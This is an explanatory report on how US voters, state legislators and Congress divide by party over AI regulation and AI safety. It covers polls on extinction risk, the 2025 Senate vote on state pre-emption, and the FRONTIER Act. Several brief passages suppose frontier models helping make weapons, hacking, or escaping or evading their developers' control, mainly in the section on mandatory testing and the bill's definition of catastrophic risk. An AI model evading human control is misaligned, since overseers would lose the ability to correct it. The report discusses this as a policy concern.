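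Weak rules can attract votes from people who want opposite things. A Republican may accept a notice requirement because it costs companies little and implies that the state approves of the technology. A Democrat may accept it as a first step. In Illinois, Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notification would do nothing about discrimination while helping employers justify using the software. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of agreement "pseudo-consensus" and expect it to break down when someone proposes a stronger rule. A bipartisan vote for a mild AI law is therefore weak evidence that the parties would agree on a strict one.

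When legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them, Republicans put private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies than Republicans did. But both parties ranked academics second, on average, on the ethical and social effects of AI.

Colorado's hearings fit these preferences well. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the insurance bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed them. One was from an industry association and the other was from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. The state's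 association of police chiefs also favoured a pause.

Business does not always push Republicans away from regulation. The American Bail Coalition, the trade group for companies that insure bail, strongly influenced Idaho's law. Risk assessment software threatened these companies because it could let more defendants go home without paying bail. The coalition's director helped draft the bill and testified for it.

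Democrats were more worried than Republicans about some uses of AI, but the parties hardly differed on others. In one survey, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of predictive policing outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. The gap was small for self-driving cars (28% and 31%) and for automated recommendations of products and news (53% and 48%).

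A bill's supporters can sometimes choose which of these arguments they get into. The researchers call this subsystem shopping, which means pursuing a goal in whichever existing policy area is most politically favourable. It resembles the older idea of venue shopping, or taking a cause to a friendlier court, committee or level of government, but it changes the subject people think they are discussing instead of the venue. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made it less of a criminal justice bill. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. This interested legislators who had been sceptical, because the bill now seemed to be about government use of AI in general.

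The cases illustrate the triggers but do little to separate their effects. Colorado's two bills differed in their subject, their witnesses, their definition of the problem and the strength of their rules, so it is hard to know which difference won over the Republicans. The strength of the rules was probably not decisive, since the tougher 2022 bill attracted more Republican votes than the 2021 bill, which required only self-testing and had no enforcement. Idaho's law had a Republican sponsor in a Republican-dominated legislature, so a simple party cue might explain that vote just as well as the change of subject does.

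About 2% of the legislators replied to the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators, and nobody replied from Texas or from California, where the fight over SB 1047 later took place. A sample with only about 43 Democrats can miss fairly large differences between the parties, so the finding of "no significant difference" does not show that the parties agreed.

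Jacobson and her colleagues also studied only laws that passed. They point out that this excludes bills that partisanship killed, where the triggers may matter most. The data cover 2019 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, and the survey introduced AI with examples such as spam filters and skin cancer diagnosis. It did not ask about frontier models. The researchers believe the chance for cooperation has since narrowed as lobbying has become better organised, but they base this on later events and other people's research.

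One result suggests that AI could have stayed out of party politics for longer. The researchers looked for the main patterns in the 91 complete sets of answers to twelve of their questions. The strongest pattern, which accounted for 54% of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern for ethics and regulation, and party was not a prominent part of it. Party was more important in another pattern, which accounted for 21%. In 2022, a legislator's party was apparently a poor predictor of how worried they were about AI.

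### Issue ownership

Parties bring reputations to a new issue. Issue ownership is the advantage a party has when voters trust it more than its rival on an issue. *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (Petrocik, 1996) builds a theory of voting on this idea. For example, a voter who trusts Republicans on crime and Democrats on health care could vote for either party, depending on which problem seems more pressing at election time. A candidate therefore gains more by drawing attention to a problem on which voters trust their party than by trying to win an argument on the other party's best subject.

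Petrocik tested the theory on presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using news reports, voters' descriptions of the country's most important problems, and their votes. He found that candidates emphasised different problems, and that the problems that worried voters influenced how they voted, even after he accounted for the usual predictors.

If the theory is right, a party should talk about AI safety when voters trust it more on the subject, and change the subject when they don't. It may also try to tie AI to an issue on which voters already trust it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) found signs of this in about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. When discussing AI's effect on work, conservative and liberal parties mostly described an opportunity and called for investment, while the radical left mostly described a threat to workers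 and called for restrictions.

Ideology was only part of the explanation. Among otherwise similar parties, those in government were more likely to present AI as an opportunity, while those in opposition focused more on threats and regulation. So an administration may sound optimistic about AI partly because it is in office. However, these speeches were about AI and work rather than AI safety, and the topic took up less than 1% of all speeches even in 2026.

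Some issues don't permanently belong to either party. In *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000*, Petrocik, Benoit and Hansen (2003) call the economy, the conduct of officials and national security performance issues, because a candidate can claim credit when things go well or blame the other side when they go badly. AI safety could easily work like this. If a model caused a disaster, the opposition would have an advantage whatever the parties had promised, and several years without a disaster would help the party in power.

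A party's reputation may affect how it governs as well as how its candidates campaign. Green and Jennings compared party reputations with the topics of American laws and State of the Union addresses from 1947 to 2012, and with their British equivalents. They wanted to know when governments concentrate on the issues their party owns and when circumstances such as divided government prevent it. The evidence supported their theory most strongly for the State of the Union address, which a president controls more fully than legislation.

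*What Is Issue Ownership and How Should We Measure It?* argues that the definition and measurement of issue ownership, which researchers often take from Petrocik's article, are both unclear. A pollster could ask which party would handle AI better, which cares about it more, or which comes to mind when people hear about it. A party could easily win on one of these questions and lose on another.

### When a president takes up an issue

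In January 2004 President George W. Bush proposed sending people to Mars. Frances Lee, a political scientist, recalls that Democrats had no position on this but soon began to think it was a waste of money. The White House had hinted that the mission would feature in the State of the Union address and then left it out. *The Unpersuaded*, a New Yorker article (Klein, 2012), describes how the episode helped shape Lee's research on presidents as party leaders.

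In Lee's explanation, one party can win an election only if the other loses, and a president's success helps the president's party. Members of the other party therefore have a reason to oppose a proposal they might otherwise have accepted. Lee assembled about 8,600 Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, including nearly 4,000 on subjects like the Mars mission that had no obvious ideological side. According to Klein, these nearly 4,000 votes split along party lines about a third of the time when the president stayed out of it, and more than half the time when the president took a stand. Votes on subjects that already divided the parties, such as taxes, became more partisan too.

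One objection is that the parties might be further apart on the president's agenda because presidents choose contentious subjects. Lee (2008), in *Dividers, Not Uniters*, controlled for issue content and analysed ideologically divisive votes separately, and still found the parties further apart on the president's agenda. Her later book, *Beyond Ideology*, has an appendix on whether presidents are more likely to take up topics on which the parties are already polarised. These controls weaken the objection, but past votes cannot rule it out as an experiment could.

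The votes Lee studied also don't reveal senators' motives. Senators may be calculating what will help their party, or they may trust a policy less when they distrust the person who would carry it out. For example, a Democrat could support a war in principle but doubt Bush's ability to run it.

Some White House staff have acted as though the effect were real. In 2010 President Barack Obama's advisers kept a payroll tax cut out of his speeches because they feared that mentioning it might "pollute the issue", one of them, David Axelrod, told Klein. Congress passed the tax cut after the midterm elections as part of a larger deal. Presidential speeches also seem to do little to persuade the public. The political scientist George Edwards found that during Ronald Reagan's presidency, public support rose for many of the programmes he opposed. If the same is true of AI, what a president says about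 its risks may have more effect on votes in Congress than on public opinion.

Senators of the president's party now vote with him almost all the time. Roll Call's *Vote Studies 2025* (2026) reports that on votes where Trump took a position in 2025, 96% of Senate Republicans and 95% of House Republicans supported him, a record for the party in the House. Roll Call's *Vote studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Senate Republicans also won 577 of the year's 616 party unity votes, in which most members of one party oppose most members of the other. Many of these votes concerned Trump's nominees rather than policy. Because so many votes already follow party lines, a president's involvement may also increase party-line voting less than it did in Lee's data.

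Partisanship does not guarantee a party-line vote on AI. For example, the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill.

### Would mandatory testing divide the parties?

Suppose Congress considered a law requiring developers to test every frontier model before release and give the results to a federal agency. The tests would check whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, how well it could hack, and whether it showed signs that it might escape its developers' control. Biden's order was a weaker version of this.

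Of the four triggers, the choice of policy tool would be the most likely to divide the parties. Republicans would find a larger federal agency with formal powers harder to accept than a testing requirement. The requirement might not be the main difficulty, because the survey found no clear party difference on compulsory risk assessments. A law that let private auditors run the tests would probably divide the parties less than one that let officials block a model's release. But Republicans who like the September accord because it is voluntary might oppose the same audits if the law required them.

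Defining the problem as weapons and hacking need not make the issue partisan. These are fairly new technical dangers in this setting, like the "black box" in Idaho, and they are close to what right-leaning news outlets already cover. The issue would become partisan if the sponsors also required tests for discrimination. Trump attacked Colorado's law on that subject in his December order, and Biden's order had covered both civil rights and frontier models, so Republicans who disliked one part had a reason to reject the whole order.

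The stakeholder factor would probably apply only in part. Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and united industry opposition would strongly influence Republicans. But both companies signed the September accord, and technology executives called for regulation that month. Banks, hospitals and power companies might even play the role that bail insurers did in Idaho. They have experienced lobbyists, and they would suffer if a company released an insufficiently tested model that was good at hacking.

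The established policy area that the tests fell under would depend on where the sponsors put them. National security is the obvious choice for winning Republican votes, and Trump's June order took that route. This works like subsystem shopping, whether or not the officials intended it. The approach has a limit, because the parties disagreed sharply about autonomous weapons. A bill about what a terrorist might do with a model could avoid that argument, but probably not if it also dealt with the Pentagon's own use of models, especially after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Combining the tests with pre-emption would also start an argument about the powers of the states.

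Lee's mechanism could already have operated twice, when Biden made testing part of his policy in 2023 and when Trump adopted a voluntary form of it in 2026. Senator Warner responded to the September accord by saying that Trump was not serious about the risks of AI, rather than opposing testing, as Democrats might have done if they cared only about denying Trump a success. His response denies the president credit while leaving Democrats free to vote for stricter tests, though one senator is not much evidence.

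## How far voters divide by party on AI risk

Most voters in both parties worry about AI, and Democrats now worry more than Republicans do. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question, and ranged from zero to 30 points in polls from September and October 2026. Some of that spread comes from wording, and some from pollsters asking about different things. A person can think AI might destroy humanity and still not want new rules, or can want new rules but change their mind when someone mentions China.

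### Whether AI is dangerous

In 2023 Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on AI risk. That April the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In July YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach. Three in four voters in each party believed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

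In Pew Research Center's regular surveys from 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The gap closed in June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats gave that answer in a survey of 5,023 adults (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The Republican share had fallen 9 points since 2023, while the Democratic share had risen from 31% in 2021. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue".

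A poll a year later gave a less clear result. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. It compared people who had voted for Trump in 2024 with people who had voted for Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters saw a significant risk, and a further 27% and 29% saw a moderate one. Harris voters were therefore 9 percentage points more likely to see at least a significant risk, and 11 points more likely to see at least a moderate one.

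| Share who see | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain destruction | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| At least a significant risk | 43% | 34% | 9 |
| At least a moderate risk | 72% | 61% | 11 |

The same share of voters on each side expects the worst from AI. Counting everyone who is at least moderately worried gives a clear majority on both sides, with an 11-point gap between them. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* used this broader count and still reported "little difference" between the parties. That is defensible, since 11 points is small by the standards of American politics, but it leaves out that Harris voters were also more likely to choose an answer stronger than "moderate".

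Other pollsters found wider gaps. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans thought there was a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In an Economist and YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But that question wasn't about extinction, so someone who mainly feared for their job could have given the same answer.

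YouGov also polled 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September, and the network reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship", according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Optimists and pessimists differed instead in whether they expected AI to take jobs.

Wording changes the overall level of fear even more than it changes the party gap. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. In the ABC poll, 33% of adults saw a "high risk", and 63% in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Opinion probably didn't move 46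 points in four months. Most people seem to be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

The best evidence on who changed their mind comes from YouGov, which compared liberals and conservatives rather than Democrats and Republicans. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The gap opened almost entirely because liberals became more worried. This is evidence of sorting, but the figures combine mild and severe concern, so they can't show whether anyone's views became more extreme.

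Pew's figures, by contrast, suggest that Republicans became less uneasy about AI in daily life between 2023 and 2025. The two results are compatible, because a conservative might get used to chatbots at work without becoming less worried about what a far more powerful system could do.

The gap between the parties also varies by type of risk. In the ABC poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and of AI eliminating many jobs. Most Democrats (68%) and most Republicans (55%) also saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions. The widest gap was on economic inequality, where 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk. The parties were arguing about inequality long before AI, and familiar disputes also divided the state legislators whom Jacobson and her colleagues studied.

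### Whether the government should act

Democrats and Republicans agree most on questions that demand little of them. *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September whether they put safety or innovation first. Democrats chose safety by 80% to 10%, and Republicans by 73% to 18%. But it is easy to prefer safety in a survey, and doing so doesn't commit anyone to supporting a law.

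The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. About 8 in 10, including most people in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The parties differed much more on the pace of AI development. They also differed on whether the government had done enough, a question University of Pennsylvania researchers asked in June and July for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

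| View | Source, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Developers should pause to reduce the risks | Blaze Media, September (Harris and Trump voters) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
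| AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times, September | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | The Pulse of NH, October | 80% | 54% | 26 |

More than half of Republicans wanted more regulation than they were getting from a Republican president, which suggests that Republican voters are not simply against rules for AI. But the result is little evidence of which rules they want, since "not doing enough" could refer to anything from prosecuting scammers to licensing frontier models.

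Quinnipiac asked a more specific question and found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Such a small opposition limits how far the parties can disagree. If Republicans made up three in ten of the sample and every opponent was a Republican, only about 30% of Republicans would have opposed the idea.

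Many people who support a pause in AI development would probably settle for something less. In the Politico poll, 48% of adults wanted developers to pause and 31% wanted them to continue. But when Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News also found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

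Some Republicans share the usual worries about AI but aren't troubled by how fast it is developing. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that she had "all the normal concerns", including that people would overuse AI and become lazy. But she expected the technology to keep progressing, so its pace "doesn't really bother" her, Daily Sabah reported.

### Whether safety is worth falling behind China

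Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would take the lead. When pollsters asked voters about this trade-off, the results depended on what voters would have to give up.

Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. Most preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A year earlier, the firm asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive, and majorities in both parties supported them.

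The Politico poll was less encouraging for supporters of a slowdown. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) notes that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. The two polls' results may differ because Change Research asked about rules and Politico asked about speed. It is easier to believe that American companies would come to no real harm from a safety rule than from a deliberate slowdown. The polls were also taken five months apart.

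CBS News found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down and also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. It is hard to do both unless China slows down too. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults thought competing with China was highly important, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think so.

Much of the disagreement about a slowdown may therefore have little to do with how dangerous people think AI is. A Trump voter who sees a moderate risk of extinction may also believe that a Chinese lead would be dangerous and that slowing down would only trade one risk for another. A Harris voter with the same fear may doubt that beating China to advanced AI would make anyone safer. Both voters could give the same answers in a poll that covers only extinction.

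### Trust in the government and in AI companies

Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats overtook Republicans as the party more skeptical that the government could regulate AI well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports the share of people in each party with little or no confidence in the government to do so. Its latest survey ran from 17 to 23 February 2026.

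| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

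The simplest explanation is that people were judging whoever ran the government. Republicans were more doubtful by 16 points in 2024, when Biden was president, and Democrats were more doubtful by 13 under Trump. By March 2025, only two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to a Pew survey of 3,605 adults. More Democrats, 54%, trusted the European Union to do so. The gap will probably reverse again when a Democrat next wins the presidency.

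Democrats have the least confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, but they are also the most likely to want it to do more. Some of them presumably distrust the government because they think it is doing too little.

Republicans and Democrats have also moved apart in their opinions of AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports on the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of well-known companies by reputation. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X moved in the same direction. Anthropic, ranked for the first time, had a gap of only 1 point. The newspaper's claim that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI companies seems too strong, since 35% of Democrats told the same pollsters that their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

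Anthropic may be the exception because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Trump publicly punished the company, which could easily have lost it some goodwill among Republicans and gained it some among Democrats. But the ranking has no earlier score for Anthropic, so it can't show whether the company's reputation changed.

Republicans now also view AI more favourably than Democrats do. In a poll of 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April 2026, 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. But Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of all adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

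### Whether Trump's "hoax" posts moved Republicans

On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. The post gave Republican voters a very clear cue about their party's position. If they followed it, fewer of them should have feared AI in October than in the summer.

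Polls that repeated a question show little sign of a large drop in concern about AI. Reuters and Ipsos asked the same question about AI in August 2025 and early October 2026, and about 62% were worried both times. Quinnipiac found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. But steady totals can hide large shifts within the parties. In Pew's surveys, 59% distrusted AI companies in both 2024 and 2026, while a 1-point gap between the parties became a 12-point gap in the other direction.

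Figures for Republicans alone are scarcer. In the Annenberg survey, which finished eight weeks before the posts, 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the ABC poll a month after the posts, 54% thought it was not doing enough. The wording differed slightly, and if about three in ten people in each sample were Republicans, chance could produce a difference of about six points. The four-point fall is therefore not evidence that the posts had an effect, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

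Comparing the Politico and ABC polls gives a better case for an effect. In Politico's mid-September poll, 34% of Trump voters saw at least a significant risk that AI would destroy humanity. In ABC's October poll, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The Democratic side barely moved, from 43% to 40%. This is what we would expect if Trump had persuaded some of his supporters. But "significant" is a weaker word than "high", and some Trump voters are independents, who were more worried than Republicans in the ABC poll. The Politico interviews also ran from the day before Trump's posts to the day after, so they don't cleanly measure opinion before the posts.

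Before Trump's September posts, Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to worry that some technology would end the human race. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans had this concern in early 2026. The question covered all technology, so these percentages aren't comparable with those from the later polls on AI.

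Even if pollsters had repeated a question exactly, they could not have isolated the effect of Trump's posts, because other events in the same weeks could also have changed opinion. Current and former Anthropic employees had just warned that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. These warnings could have frightened Republicans while Trump was reassuring them, leaving overall concern among Republicans unchanged. Trump's message also changed when he signed the accord with AI companies two weeks after the posts.

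It is also unclear what Republicans would have thought if Trump had kept quiet. Liberals became much more afraid of AI between 2023 and 2026, and conservatives did not. Conservatives might not have changed in any case, or they might have grown more worried too if leaders they trusted had not played down the danger. The polls are consistent with both explanations. Most polls also interview new people each time, so Republicans would appear less worried as a group if a few of the worried ones had started calling themselves independents.

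### What an experiment could show

A survey experiment can avoid most of these problems. Researchers could divide Republicans at random into three groups and ask them all the same question about AI risk. One group would first read an unattributed statement that the risk is a hoax, another would first read the same statement attributed to Trump, and the third would read nothing. Comparing the two groups that read the statement would show the effect of Trump's name, and comparing the unattributed statement with no statement would show the effect of the argument. Because the groups are random, news events would affect all three alike.

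There does not seem to be a published experiment like this on AI risk, although several studies come close. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed messages about AI's environmental effects to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive messages made people more optimistic and reduced their support for regulation, so a short text can change what people want the government to do about AI, at least immediately after they read it. The researchers varied whether the messages were positive or negative but did not vary which party they came from.

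The Institute for Family Studies is a conservative research group that opposes pre-emption of state AI laws. In its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, than with one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Each speaker made a different statement, so voters may have preferred the Pope's argument, the Pope himself, or both.

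In August, Wang (2026) registered an experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, to test the role of identity. It would ask 600 to 800 people to think about their economic group, their cultural group or neither, and then to answer questions about AI policy and divide $100 among four organisations. The results could help explain why people see AI as a class issue or a cultural one, but the design doesn't mention any politician by name.

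The closest evidence on the effect of Trump's name comes from other issues. In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking*, people adjusted their positions to match Trump's when they learned what his were. Caring personally about an issue weakened this effect when his position went against their party's usual one, as when he gave Republicans a liberal cue, and strengthened it when his position agreed with the party's.

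It is hard to know which of these cases AI would resemble. Opposition to regulation is a familiar Republican position, and Republicans who read the "hoax" posts as opposing regulation might follow Trump more readily the more AI matters to them. But Republicans also have a tradition of taking threats to national security and the family seriously, and those who see AI as such a threat could care a great deal about it and ignore him.

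## How far Congress divides by party on AI

Members of Congress divide by party over AI more sharply than voters do, though they seem to divide less over safety rules than over AI in general. In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an assistant editor at NOTUS, classified 256 members by their views on AI. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive and under 15% were critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical and under 15% were positive.

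### What the count measured

Mathur collected members' public statements and bills and labeled each member critical, positive or mixed. Mathur usually labeled members critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards, and positive if they had called for deregulation to help AI. Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, and Mathur changed some labels in response.

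The 256 members in the sample are slightly under half of Congress. The sample excludes members who have said nothing about AI. They probably have weaker views than those who have, so Congress as a whole may be less divided than the sample. The published subtotals (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255, but one missing member hardly affects the percentages.

A bigger problem is that the labels may not show what members think about AI safety. Mathur's example of a positive member is Mike Lee, a Utah Republican who wrote an article supporting faster permits for AI infrastructure. The examples of critical positions are a bill to preserve state AI laws and a remark about privacy by Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. None of these is about whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control. A senator could easily want both faster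 permits for data centres and compulsory tests for frontier models.

Democratic offices also influenced how their members were classified. The first version of the list put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, which would have raised the share to about two thirds. After Mathur's email, their offices replied, often anxiously, that "critical" was too simple. Dave Min of California had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI. His new statement began with exciting innovation, and Mathur moved him to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was very positive rather than mixed.

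These Democrats may really have mixed views, or they may not want to look hostile to an industry that spends heavily on elections. Either way, Republicans were more comfortable being the party of AI than Democrats were being the party against it. None of the Republicans who spoke to Mathur opposed all regulation.

### How the Senate reached 99 to 1

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a block on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The margin depended heavily on what happened on the final day, although people often cite the vote as proof that the parties agree about AI.

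The House had passed a ten-year block on enforcing state AI laws. To keep it in a bill that needed only a simple majority, senators had to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which excludes provisions that have little to do with taxes or spending. So Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the block into a condition on federal money. In the last version, states that wanted part of a new $500 million fund for AI would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

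The condition solved the procedural problem but provoked political opposition. Campaigners warned that the wording put a state's share of the whole $42 billion federal broadband programme at risk, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that the opposition grew to include 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a press secretary in Trump's first term, led the governors.

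Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the most outspoken Republican opponent, then made a deal with Cruz that shortened the block on state AI laws to five years and exempted some of them, including laws that protect children and artists. Campaigners attacked what they saw as a loophole in the exemptions, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal. She said the text could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", in a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. She and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, led an amendment to delete the whole section.

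Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reports that Cruz told the Senate the deal "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He then voted to delete his own provision. He also said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the provision.

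The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats. If every Democrat wanted the section gone, four Republicans were enough to delete it. The other 48 Republican votes are very weak evidence of opposition, because once Cruz had given up, a senator who liked the block had nothing to gain by defending it and would annoy a governor at home. So between four and 52 Republicans opposed the block on its merits. Nobody tested whether the five-year version had a majority, so Cruz may have been right that it did.

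The vote was also about who should regulate AI, so it is weak evidence of senators' views on safety. Blackburn didn't object to pre-emption in principle but wanted Congress to pass its own protections for children and privacy first. Tillis, the one senator who voted to keep the block, said in September 2026 that the danger from AI was "not a hoax". The vote does show that Republican leaders could not easily take power from the states without offering anything in its place, and this has remained difficult since.

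### Pre-emption after the vote

The proposed ban on state AI laws returned within five months. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes Republicans as openly split over it in November 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who was about to leave the House, wrote that states must keep the right to make their own laws on AI "and anything else". Supporters tried and failed to attach the ban to the annual defence bill, and Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December.

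The next attempt came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-chaired the House task force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use the models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check them every six months.

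DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that an official commission of House Democrats opposed the draft within hours. Labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which critics found hard to distinguish from abolishing them.

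The draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, so the sponsors split it up (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Eleven bills on research, education and similar matters passed the Science Committee in July but had not reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party.

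### The FRONTIER Act

The bill puts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the ones below it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the thresholds, which are based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
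| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Let a licensed outside organisation continually assess its safety measures |

The safety framework must address catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. It covers most of what people mean by AI safety but leaves out discrimination, deepfakes and jobs.

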